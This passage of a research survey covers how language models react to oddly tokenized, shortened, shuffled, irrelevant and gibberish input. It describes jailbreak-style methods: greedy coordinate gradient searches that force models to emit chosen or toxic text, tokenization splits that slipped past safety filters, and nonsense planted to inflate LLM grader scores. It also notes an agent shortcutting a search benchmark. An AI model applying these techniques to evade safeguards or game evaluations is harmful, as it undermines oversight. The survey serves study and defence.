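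Jain and colleagues found signs of that earlier learning inside OLMo-2-7B. They gave it programming problems in canonical and non-canonical tokens and compared its internal representations of the prompt's last token. Over the course of pretraining, the two representations grew closer in the early and middle layers but never became identical. In the final layer the average difference grew, but that layer only rescales the previous layer's output, so the growth may partly be due to scale.

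The model also solved more of the oddly tokenized problems as pretraining went on, with a sharp rise at instruction tuning. Its success with normal tokens rose at the same points, so this experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from tolerating odd tokenization better and how much came from programming better.

Even at temperature 0, splitting the same text into different tokens can change the model's output. Jain and colleagues sampled answers by varying the split, and some splits led to correct programs that ordinary sampling had missed. They also cite research in which non-canonical splits of harmful requests got past safety filters.

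### Other languages

English is a favourable case because tokenizers learn their vocabularies from text that contains a lot of English. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages on six tasks. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model lost on average.

| Model | Loss with random splits | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
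| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's losses are about twice what Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model in English, although the tasks differ. Qwen stayed close to its normal accuracy in English even with very fine splits, but its accuracy fell more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. Ghosh and Jyothi report that languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces were more sensitive to the splits. Within English, questions whose words were already broken into more pieces were also more sensitive, but this pattern was much weaker within Basque and Italian.

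The drop in accuracy could come from longer inputs rather than the unusual splits. To check, Ghosh and Jyothi used only splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical version. Accuracy on science questions still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, but it hardly changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%). Their conclusion that the performance gap largely persists is too strong, since the average loss across the 24 languages they list was under three percentage points, less than half the loss any of the models showed on these questions with unrestricted random splits. Splits of nearly normal length probably also move fewer boundaries, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss comes from length.

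A small loss doesn't always mean a model is flexible. When Telugu text was split into single characters, Qwen's score fell from 42.7% to 42.0%, and Gemma's from 44.8% to 36.0%. But Qwen's normal tokenization of Telugu is already close to single characters, so the test barely changed its input. Ghosh and Jyothi left Telugu and several similar languages out of their main results for this reason.

The two studies differ on which tasks are affected most. Zheng and colleagues found that written answers held up better than multiple choice, perhaps because the model soon has its own normally tokenized words to build on. Ghosh and Jyothi found the opposite. Their two written tasks required copying an exact phrase from a passage or solving a mathematics problem in several steps, where one misread word can make the answer wrong. The kind of question may therefore matter more than the form of the answer.

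Ghosh and Jyothi also tried to make Qwen less sensitive to the cuts by further training it on about 1,100 English science questions, each shown in 30 versions with different cuts. Average accuracy across all languages on randomly split questions rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but training on 30 copies of the canonical version instead raised it to 73.7%. Accuracy on normal text also improved, so the relative loss from random splits stayed at about 8.6%.

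### Questions cut down to a word or two

Changing the cuts preserves every letter, but deleting words can remove information for good. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how little of a question some models needed. They measured the importance of each word by how far the model's confidence in its answer fell without it:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

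Here x is the question, y is the model's original answer and f is the probability it gives that answer. Feng and colleagues removed the least important word, recalculated the importance of the rest, and repeated this as long as the answer stayed the same. In practice they used a faster approximation of the formula and explored several possible deletions at each step to find the shortest question.

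One passage described how Nikola Tesla spent money from John Jacob Astor on experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortened reading-comprehension questions averaged 2.3 words. People who saw the shortened questions scored 31.7, while those who saw the full ones scored 80.6.

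In another example, a passage named the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The model rated "Broncos" as the least important word. Without it, nobody could tell which team the question was about, yet the model kept giving the right answer with a confidence of around 0.9 until only "Where did practice Super?" remained.

The model still had the whole passage and could choose whatever phrase in it looked most like an answer, so it didn't get the answer from the word "did" alone. These were also small models built for a single task, and they couldn't reply that a question made no sense. Feng and colleagues attribute the high confidence to training, which rewards a model for being confident in the right answer to proper questions but never teaches it to be less confident on broken ones.

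### Shuffled words

Word-order studies from the same period kept all the words and changed only their positions. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested classifiers based on BERT and two of its relatives on six yes-or-no tasks. They selected examples that a classifier had answered correctly, balanced the two answers so that guessing would score 50%, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. Their sensitivity score runs from 0, when shuffling makes no difference, to 1, when accuracy falls to chance:

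sensitivity = (100 − accuracy after shuffling) / (100 − 50)

| Task | Still correct after shuffling | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 0.99 |
| Does one text follow from another? | 75.7% | 0.49 |
| Are two questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 0.34 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9% | 0.32 |
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 84.0% | 0.32 |
| Does a text answer the question? | 89.4% | 0.21 |

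In the grammar task, the classifiers correctly labeled most of the shuffled sentences ungrammatical. They scored only about 50% because they were graded on the labels of the original sentences, half of which were grammatical. These models could detect broken word order but mostly ignored it in tasks that weren't about grammar.

They relied on individual words instead. A review that called a film's performances "thrilling" was still classified as positive when its words were reordered. When a task involved two sentences, some attention heads matched words shared by both, wherever they appeared. This shortcut causes mistakes. Swapping two nouns can turn a question about how smoking marijuana gives you lung cancer into one about how "smoking cancer" gives you "lung marijuana". After such swaps, the classifiers for duplicate questions still gave the original answer 86.9% of the time.

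In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They shuffled the words of each sentence pair in 100 ways, leaving no word in its original place. One model, RoBERTa, labelled 90.6% of the original pairs correctly. For 98.7% of the pairs, it labelled at least one shuffled version correctly.

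The 98.7% figure is famous but isn't very informative, because with three labels and 100 tries per pair, a model guessing at random would almost certainly find the right label at least once for every pair. A better measure is how often shuffled versions kept the correct label, which was about 71% of the time among pairs RoBERTa labelled correctly in their normal order. The model also gave those labels with high confidence, so it wasn't guessing.

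Sinha and colleagues also gave 200 shuffled pairs to two experts, who labelled 58% and 38% correctly. The comparison favours RoBERTa because the researchers had picked only pairs that it got right, but it still shows that the model could use word combinations that people found hard to interpret.

Feng and Sinha both tried to correct the overconfidence by training models to spread their probabilities evenly on broken input. After this training, Feng's shortened reading questions averaged 5.0 words, up from 2.3. In Sinha's experiment, the share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, about what a model would score by giving every shuffled pair the same label. Accuracy on normal text didn't fall in either case.

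### Prompts that improve after pruning

Feng's deletions left the answer unchanged. Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, looked for deletions that make a modern language model's answers better. Their partial context hypothesis holds that some of a prompt's tokens, kept in their original order, can work much better than the whole prompt. They also expect such remnants to match or beat the unreadable prompts that other programs find by searching the entire vocabulary. (A later section covers the pruning of prompts that were gibberish from the start.)

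In one example, Wang and colleagues removed words from a known prompt for arithmetic problems, which begins "Let's work this out step by step" and continues "to be sure we have the right answer". With the full prompt, OpenAI's InstructGPT solved 81.5% of a set of problems, compared with 78.7% for the older "Let's think step by step". With the shortened version, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", it solved 86.7%.

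Most of their experiments use prompts that contain worked examples, such as a film review followed by its correct label. Their simpler method goes through the prompt from left to right and tries deleting each token. It accepts a deletion if the prompt still scores at least about 96% of the best score so far on a set of labelled test items, and it repeats these passes until it can delete no more tokens. Accepting slightly worse prompts helps the search avoid dead ends.

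The stronger method, PromptQuine, imitates evolution. It starts with many copies of the prompt and deletes one to four random tokens at a time. It makes further copies of those that score best on a few labelled items, and new versions replace old ones. At the end, it picks the survivor that scores best on a larger set of labelled items. The table shows the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on six classification tasks.

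| Prompt | One worked example | Four worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Pruned from left to right | 74.8% | 77.3% |
| Pruned by PromptQuine | 77.5% | 81.3% |

PromptQuine deleted about half of the tokens in prompts with one worked example. The accuracy gains varied a lot between tasks. With four examples, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 93.1% at telling subjective from objective sentences, but only from 94.8% to 96.4% at telling positive from negative film reviews.

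Deleting words doesn't by itself improve accuracy. When a prompt-shortening tool removed 71% of the tokens from the one-example prompts, average accuracy dropped to 55.7%. The full prompts in the table were also arbitrary starting points, while the pruned ones were chosen because they scored best on labelled data. A fairer comparison is with Promptbreeder, which uses a language model to evolve better instructions in ordinary language and reached 75.8% with one example. PromptQuine scored higher than Promptbreeder, but by a much smaller margin than over the unpruned prompt.

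The pruned prompts were still sensitive to small changes in the original prompt. When Wang and colleagues changed only its separators, spacing, signal words and minor wording before pruning, accuracy on one task ranged from 60.8% to 75.1%.

### What has to survive

The pruned prompts often kept the label words, such as "great" for a positive review. When Wang and colleagues removed those words, performance fell slightly on average. It fell much further when they removed the whole output part of each example, including signal words like "Sentiment:". Performance apparently depends on the examples showing an input followed by a label, and much of the surrounding grammar can be removed.

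Wang and colleagues have no explanation for one result. When the labels were arbitrary words, the full prompts did no better than chance, but some pruned versions worked nearly as well as prompts with sensible labels, especially in a model with 70 billion parameters.

Which words appear matters more than their order when the answer is somewhere in the text. The models in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* coped well with reasoning whose words were in random order, but scored only 0% to 2.7% when random words replaced the original ones, even though common words stayed common. A model with only pretraining tolerated the shuffling about as well as one with further training in reasoning, so unlike the fluent answers to oddly cut text, this tolerance doesn't depend on later training.

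Models register word order internally. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how closely two models agree on which sentences are similar. The agreement score was 0.47 when both received intact sentences and 0.44 when one received paraphrases, but 0.22 when one received the same words in shuffled order. Shuffling made almost no difference in the first layer, and the gap appeared in later layers, which suggests that early processing mostly records which words are present.

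Shuffling words greatly reduces performance on tasks that depend on a word's position. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two multilingual models on filling in missing words. They averaged 44% and 33% accuracy on normal sentences, and close to zero on fully shuffled ones in every language. Milder changes that moved the subject and object lowered accuracy more in English than in German, where word endings and small grammatical words also help show who did what.

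*The Order Effect* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did worse when researchers rearranged parts of a prompt whose order shouldn't matter, such as two sentences the model had to compare. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't prevent the drop in performance.

*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* points out that the words of a shuffled sentence may fit together in more than one valid order. When they do, no reader can be sure which order was the original. For example, "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words. A model that receives them shuffled can report that a chase involved a dog and a cat, but it can only guess which animal chased the other.

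## Nonsense sentences and irrelevant text that still steer the answer

A shuffled question still contains the words of a real question, but researchers have also given models text that has the form of a question or an instruction and is irrelevant to the task. Such text can change a model's answer, though in several of the experiments the part that causes the change has more meaning than it appears to.

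### Familiar sentence patterns

"Quickly sit Paris clouded?" means nothing, but it has roughly the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?", and a model may answer "France" to both. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues use this pair in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) to illustrate a shortcut that models can learn. If questions about countries often follow one sequence of parts of speech in the training data, a model may associate that sequence with countries and rely on it instead of the meaning.

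They tested this under controlled conditions by further training three OLMo-2 models on about 21,600 statements of fact drawn from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. A place, for example, "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They kept the wording equally vague throughout so that it would not reveal the subject. The models then had to supply the missing name in new versions of the sentences. The table shows how often they were right.

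| Version of the sentence | 1B model | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in training | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Same pattern, synonyms | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Same pattern, antonyms | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Same pattern, random words | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Same meaning, new pattern | 53% | 75% | 84% |
| Pattern of another kind of fact | 42% | 51% | 40% |
| Pattern of another kind of fact, random words | 25% | 27% | 24% |

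Replacing words with antonyms hardly affected accuracy, even though it can turn "Where is Paris located?" into "Where is Paris undefined?". Rewording a sentence in a new pattern without changing its meaning lowered accuracy by 40 points in the smallest model and 10 in the largest. Using the sentence pattern of another kind of fact lowered it by 41 to 54 points.

The results for random words don't support the Paris example very well. Models gave the expected answer to these sentences at most about a quarter of the time, and did so slightly more often with the wrong pattern than with the right one. If the pattern alone could produce the answer, the right pattern should have done better. Zewe writes in MIT News that models often still answered correctly "even when the question was complete nonsense", which is true of the antonyms but not of the random words.

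The design also made the pattern useful to the models, because it was the only clue besides the name itself to which fact the sentence was about. Paris has an established relationship with many things besides France, so a model that gives another answer after a vague sentence in the genre pattern hasn't clearly misunderstood anything. The experiment shows that models can learn to link patterns with subjects, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary training teaches them to.

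Shaib and colleagues tested existing models using Flan, a training collection that turns labelled data into instructions with a limited set of fixed wordings. In one task, the models classified the sentiment of short messages. For each message, the researchers separated the wordings that had led a model to the right answer from those that hadn't, and replaced words in both groups with synonyms. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 100% in the first group and 44% in the second. OLMo-2-7B scored 85% and 48%, and GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

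These gaps look large, but the way the groups were formed would produce a gap in any model that is sensitive to wording, whatever the cause, because a light rewrite of an instruction that worked will usually do better than a light rewrite of one that failed. OLMo is also the only one of these models known to have trained on the data, and its results don't fit the proposed shortcut. By the paper's criteria, a model that relies on grammatical patterns should still do well when antonyms or random words fill a familiar pattern. OLMo scored 46% with antonyms and 15% with random words, which is closer to the paper's profile of a model that relies on particular words.

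GPT-4o gave a stranger result on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Among the wordings that had worked, it scored 44% when synonyms replaced words in the instruction and 89% when random words did. The prompt still contained the two sentences, so the model may have inferred the task from them. If so, a nonsense instruction would do little harm.

Shaib and colleagues also found that adding sentence patterns from harmless training tasks could make a model refuse harmful requests less often, but some patterns made it refuse more often.

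### Irrelevant system prompts

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's message. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that were unrelated to the task but still raised a model's score. Most of the prompts they found were readable, unlike many optimised prompts that also beat human-written ones.

The researchers had Qwen3.5-27B write 24 candidate texts in the style of secret dossiers, rituals or a night watchman's notes. A filter rejected any that contained words related to the task, such as "equation" for a mathematics benchmark. They scored the rest on training questions, kept the best five and had the model write 24 variations on them. After three of these rounds, which brought the total to about 96 candidates, they used a separate set of questions to choose a winner and another set to test it.

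The four target models had between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters, and the seven benchmarks covered mathematics, medicine, science, general knowledge and murder mysteries. Batorski and colleagues compared the winners with seven general-purpose prompts, including "Let's think step by step", and with PromptWizard, a program that improves relevant instructions for a particular benchmark. The table shows average accuracy across the benchmarks.

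| Model | Best general-purpose prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |

The irrelevant prompts scored about 8 points higher than the best general-purpose prompt in OLMo and 13 points higher in the larger Qwen model, but no higher in the two small models.

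Luck in picking the best of 96 prompts doesn't explain the advantage, at least in the larger models. If all the candidates were equally good and the winner had just been lucky on the training questions, its advantage would have disappeared on the test questions, but it didn't. Still, the search tried about 96 prompts to find one that suited a particular model, while the general-purpose prompts weren't selected this way. PromptWizard is a fairer comparison because it also searches. The irrelevant prompts beat it by 3 to 5 points in three models and fell just short of it in OLMo.

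The main comparison leaves out both the average candidate prompt and a run with no system prompt, so it shows that a search can find irrelevant prompts that work well, but not that irrelevant text tends to help.

### What the irrelevant prompts had in common

The winning prompts were about irrelevant subjects, but they also told the model how to respond. Batorski and colleagues had instructed the generator to "subtly induce a disciplined response style". Every prompt had to ask for a direct answer and end with a rule about the format of the last line.

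The format rule probably explains part of the gain. With the general-purpose prompts, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 47% to 83% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while the much smaller OLMo reached 90% with an irrelevant prompt. The larger model could surely solve more than that, so perhaps its answers were cut off by a length limit, or the scoring program failed to find them. A prompt that demands one short final answer would fix either problem, even if the rest of its text is irrelevant. Batorski and colleagues cite research suggesting that rigid answer matching can exaggerate the effect of prompts.

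Their transfer tests also support this. When they used the prompts found for OLMo on medical questions to test models on GSM8K, accuracy fell to 14% for OLMo, 2% for Llama and 0.1% for the small Qwen model. The medical questions were multiple choice, so those prompts presumably called for a letter, whereas GSM8K requires a number. Batorski and colleagues think the poor transfer shows that each prompt suits one combination of model and benchmark. But for Qwen3.5-27B, one prompt shared across all seven benchmarks did as well as seven separate prompts, averaging 73.3%, which suggests that the shared prompt has a general effect on how that model responds.

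Format can't explain the whole effect, however. On the murder mysteries, the small Qwen model scored close to chance with the format rule alone. It did better when the prompt also included a role, a tone of voice and a statement of duty, and best when a list of prohibitions was added to those. Judging by the steps between scores, that test had only about 50 questions, so each answer changed the score by about two points.

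The same search could also target other behaviour, such as always choosing the first option. With the resulting prompts, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A in at least 99% of cases on all three benchmarks tested, more often than when Batorski and colleagues told it directly to pick the first answer. However, they had suggested phrases to the generator such as "the initial path is the only path", which almost restates the direct instruction. They measured relevance by comparing average embeddings of the prompts and the task descriptions, which could easily miss such a hint.

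The method did worse when a figurative hint was harder to write. Qwen3.5-27B gave a prime number 66% of the time when told directly to give only primes, but only 15% of the time with an irrelevant prompt. All four models gave primes 14% to 15% of the time with irrelevant prompts, which may be no more than the usual share of prime answers in GSM8K.

### Prompts made mostly of gibberish

In another test, Batorski and colleagues asked for prompts in which 65% to 90% of the tokens were invented syllables, digits and punctuation. They ran the test only on GPQA, a set of very difficult four-option science questions on which guessing would score 25%.

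| Model | Best general-purpose prompt | Readable irrelevant prompt | Mostly gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |

For Llama and OLMo, Batorski and colleagues compare the gibberish with weaker general-purpose prompts, which scored 28.9% and 25.6%, even though their main results include the better scores shown here. Compared with those better scores, gibberish clearly beat the general-purpose prompts only in Qwen3.5-27B. The scores differ by multiples of 1.1 points, which implies about 90 test questions, so most of the smaller differences amount to a few questions.

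The gibberish prompts kept the format rule and up to about 20 ordinary English words, which instructed the model to answer directly with a letter. The model may have followed the English and ignored the gibberish. Testing the English words alone would show whether the gibberish had any effect.

Gibberish made the small models answer incorrectly about as often as readable prompts did, with the three smallest getting 76% to 83% of answers wrong. But random guessing gives 75% wrong answers, so these prompts may only have stopped the models from using what little they knew. Gibberish was much worse at making models choose option A. Qwen3.5-27B chose it 57% of the time, down from almost 100% with readable prompts. The readable prompts may have worked by hinting at the first option, which gibberish can't do.

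### Literary nonsense

Nonsense can also affect a model's judgement of a text. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP report, covers experiments by Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Heilig asked OpenAI's models to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality. He began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera, then made the text more and more far-fetched by adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon.

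The most extreme versions were close to meaningless. GPT gave a high rating to one that began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Heilig repeated the tests many times on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest at the time, and found that they consistently preferred the nonsense, even with reasoning turned on. The report gives no average scores, so the size of the preference is unclear.

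A high score for literary quality may be defensible, since the sentence imitates a recognisable kind of experimental prose and some readers might prefer it to three flat statements about the rain. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved, told AFP it wasn't clear that people are so different from language models.

Heilig's other experiment avoids most of this difficulty. He added nonsense to an argument and asked the model to evaluate it, and the score sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A careful reader might reasonably mark an argument down for containing gibberish, but a higher score is a mistake whatever the reader's taste in prose, because gibberish adds no reason to believe the conclusion.

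Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards he noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognise them. The AFP report includes no comment from OpenAI. The model might also have learned the phrases from training on his publication. In either case, a model that recognises the published phrases could still overrate new ones, so repeating the old test would give too favourable a result.

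### A comparison with human readers

In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) asked sixteen crowdworkers and two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate how much sense the same odd sentences made, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 200 sentences came from five research collections and included "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" and "Every pie knows Eva".

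The models gave lower ratings than the people did. The human average was about 3.9, near the middle of the scale, while Llama's most common rating was 1 and Phi's was 2. Some sentences that researchers had classed as impossible made perfect sense to the human raters.

The models could nevertheless invent situations in which the sentences made sense. With such a context, the average human rating rose to 5.3 or 5.4, depending on which model had written it. Both raters gave the thunderstorm sentence a 1 on its own, but its rating rose to 6 with Llama's description of lightning that made the objects in a portrait appear to run. The models apparently didn't come up with such situations when they rated the bare sentences. The people may have had an advantage because they alternated between sentences with and without a context, which reminded them to imagine one.

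These results are compatible with Heilig's. Olsen and Padó asked about sense, not literary quality, and they used much smaller models. A model could rate a sentence as both meaningless and well written without contradicting itself. Testing whether models do this would require asking the same model both questions about the same sentences, and asking a group of readers too. The group would need to be large because Olsen and Padó's raters agreed only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship).

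### When one model grades another

Developers increasingly use models to judge other models' output, including to pick the better response in preference alignment. If the judging model picks ornate nonsense, the model being trained will learn to produce it. Heilig warns that such effects could pass from one version to the next, and The Star reports that he saw this in his own tests.

The search by Batorski and colleagues shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Their program wrote candidates, scored them by how many questions the model answered correctly, kept the best and varied those. If a grader with Heilig's preference supplied the scores instead, the same procedure would keep whatever nonsense the grader liked and refine it in each round.

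It also matters who controls the irrelevant text. *Spurious Prompts* put it in the system prompt, which is normally controlled by whoever runs the grader. Heilig put it in the text being graded, where any author could put it. Shevlin gives the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions, and says that processes with little human oversight could be "ripe for exploitation".

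Some graders may also disagree for reasons unrelated to the work they judge. In Olsen and Padó's study, when sentences had a context, Phi gave them the highest rating 18 times as often as Llama did. In Shaib's sentiment results, replacing a few words in the instruction with synonyms can change a model's verdict on the same text. A score from one model with one wording of the instruction is therefore weak evidence of quality.

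Developers can test a grader for Heilig's effect without defining good prose. They can have it score the same argument with and without an added nonsense sentence, using a newly written one each time, and count how often the addition raises the score.

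## Gibberish that makes a model say a chosen sentence

A search program can find gibberish that makes a language model write a sentence chosen in advance. Cherepanova and Zou named such input "LM Babel" in a paper for a 2024 machine-learning workshop, and an optimised prompt of this kind is called a Babel prompt.

In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), Geiping, Shu and colleagues had already used gibberish to make Meta's Llama 2 return a particular web address. Their message consisted only of Chinese characters and meant nothing to Chinese speakers. Cherepanova and Zou studied such prompts systematically, using 800 target sentences and four models.

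### How the search works

The program needs a measure of how close a prompt is to working. It uses the loss, which falls as the model gives the target sentence a higher probability:

loss(prompt) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the i-th token of the target. The loss would be zero if the model were certain to write the whole target.

A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 640,000 single-token changes, too many to test at every step. Cherepanova and Zou therefore used greedy coordinate gradient, a method that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for finding jailbreaks. It repeats four steps:

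1. For each position in the prompt, the program calculates a gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if any other token stood there.
2. It lists the most promising replacements for each position.
3. It picks replacements at random from those lists, makes a batch of prompts that each differ from the current one by a single token, and runs the model on all of them to get their true losses.
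4. It keeps the prompt with the lowest loss and starts again.

The third step is necessary because a gradient describes very small changes to the numbers that represent a token, whereas replacing a token changes those numbers a lot. Many replacements that look promising from the gradient therefore turn out to be bad.

Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights, so this method doesn't work directly on a model available only through a chat window. For each sentence, Cherepanova and Zou ran 1,000 rounds with 256 candidates each, testing up to 256,000 prompts. Each set of 200 sentences took roughly 100 hours on a graphics processor, or about half an hour per sentence.

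### Which sentences the search could produce

The 800 targets were opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, first sentences of corporate emails, and toxic strings from AdvBench, a collection of harmful text. The models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat and of Vicuna, a model trained on chatbot conversations that users had shared. The table shows how often a 20-token prompt made the model write the exact target.

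| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails | Toxic strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

The search succeeded much more often with short targets. For targets of up to 10 tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time with Vicuna-7B and 71% with Llama-2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it succeeded less than 20% of the time with Vicuna-7B and less than 10% with Llama-2-7B.

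Success falls more steeply than it would if longer sentences only added more chances for a wrong token. If Vicuna got each token right independently, a 91% success rate on 10 tokens would imply about 79% on 25. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the gibberish mainly influences the first few tokens, after which the model increasingly follows its own text. Lengthening the gibberish prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate with Llama-2-7B from 40% to 67% on Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% on headlines.

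Cherepanova and Zou also argue that the search works better for target text that the model rates as more probable. Of the four sets of targets, the two easiest had the lowest average perplexity, but four is a small sample, and individual sentences showed no clear trend. The stronger evidence is that the search succeeded less than 3% of the time when the targets were random token strings.

Toxic sentences were the easiest targets for every model. Cherepanova and Zou infer from this that safety training may not extend to gibberish, but low perplexity could also explain the result. A fair test would compare toxic and harmless sentences of equal length and perplexity.

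Stronger evidence comes from a test that asked the models in plain English to repeat each target and recorded the average loss per token. (The paper calls these figures perplexities, but many are below 1, the lowest possible perplexity, so they must be logarithms of perplexity.) With the English request, Llama-2-7B's loss was 2.5 for toxic sentences and between 1.9 and 2.3 for the others. With Babel prompts, toxic sentences had the lowest loss, at 0.48. Llama-2-13B showed the same reversal. The Llama models apparently resisted repeating toxic text when asked in plain English, but not when prompted with gibberish.

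The Babel prompts also had lower losses than the English requests for harmless sentences in both Llama models, though generally not in Vicuna. The comparison seems to include only successful Babel prompts, and Llama 2 often begins a reply with a phrase like "Sure!", which makes the target less probable as the first thing it writes. The lower losses therefore don't mean that gibberish is clearer to Llama than English.

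### Better searches and newer models

A failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new search programs and scored them by how well a 15-token prompt could force a model to produce 10 random tokens. When the prompt is longer than the target, an instruction to repeat the target should work, so a solution is known to exist. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 noticed this within eight attempts and put the target into the starting prompt. The researchers excluded that shortcut because they wanted better search methods.

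The agents found some. On new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest existing method had an average loss of 4.02, or 2.45 after extensive tuning. The best program by Claude Opus 4.6 had an average loss of 0.26. Most of the progress came from combining and adjusting published methods. The new programs also beat the old ones across a group of five models that included Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. *Claudini* reports losses rather than exact matches, so its results can't be compared with the 3% figure. They do suggest that the 2024 success rates understate how well a search can work on small open models.

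### Signs of structure

Babel prompts mix word fragments, several languages, brackets and bits of code. On average, only about 2 of a prompt's 20 tokens also appear in the target sentence, and prompts that share more tokens with the target are not significantly more successful.

Many of the other tokens are still related to the target. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contain "wiki" or "ipedia", and prompts for headlines sometimes contain "news" or "title". The Wikipedia words indicate the kind of document the sentence comes from, though they never appear in the targets. The model probably knows this kind of document from pretraining.

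Counting shared tokens also misses hints that use different words. In one published example, the target was a headline about a missing 39-year-old woman, and the prompt contained "thirty nin woman". Another target was a sentence about a Manchester Airport building that was still closed after a crack appeared in a wall at a gate. Its prompt contained "Airport building", "crack", "Wall", "Gate" and "Liverpool Gazette" among the symbols. Llama wrote the target sentence and then attributed the story to the Liverpool Gazette. These examples show that some Babel prompts are less meaningless than they look. Cherepanova and Zou picked the examples, however, so they don't show how common such hints are.

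Cherepanova and Zou also looked for order in the prompts. Llama-2-7B assigned Babel prompts about as low a probability as random strings. But the Babel prompts had slightly lower conditional entropy than random strings, meaning that each token was less uncertain given the previous one. Their conditional entropy was 13.08, compared with 13.35 for random strings and 12.06 for natural prompts.

These numbers seem too high for conditional entropies. Eight hundred prompts of 20 tokens contain only 16,000 tokens, so if tokens were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, most would occur once or not at all. A token that occurs once has only one successor, and the paper's formula would give that successor a probability of 1. The conditional entropy of the random strings should therefore be close to zero. The reported figures look more like the entropy of whole token pairs, or of single tokens.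 If so, frequent use of "wiki" and certain punctuation could explain the small difference between Babel and random prompts, without anything resembling grammar.

The third sign of structure is in the models' internal representations. Cherepanova and Zou plotted the final-layer representation of each prompt's last token in two dimensions. In the Llama models, Babel, natural and random prompts formed separate clusters, and in Vicuna the Babel prompts lay between the natural and random ones. Prompts from AutoPrompt, an older search method that succeeded only 15% of the time on Wikipedia sentences with Llama-2-7B, fell into the same cluster as the other Babel prompts.

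However, the model uses that final representation to choose its next token. After a Babel prompt, the next token usually begins the target sentence, while after a random string it usually begins a reply saying that the question makes no sense. The plot may therefore separate the prompts by what the model is about to write, whether or not the prompts have any structure.

### One changed token

Babel prompts break easily. Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of the successful prompts fail, and changing two or more made over 90% fail. Moving tokens did slightly less damage, but over 95% of the prompts failed when four or more tokens were out of place. Ordinary text is far more robust, since models often still answer correctly when all the words of a sentence are out of order.

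The search procedure probably explains much of this. It lowers the loss of one exact string and doesn't favour prompts that still work after small changes. Several defences described later exploit this weakness.

Removing all punctuation broke 97% of the prompts. Cherepanova and Zou tested this because punctuation is so common in the Llama prompts, so the test removed many tokens at once. Since changing two tokens of any kind already breaks over 90% of prompts, the result is weak evidence that punctuation has a special role.

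### Why working prompts exist at all

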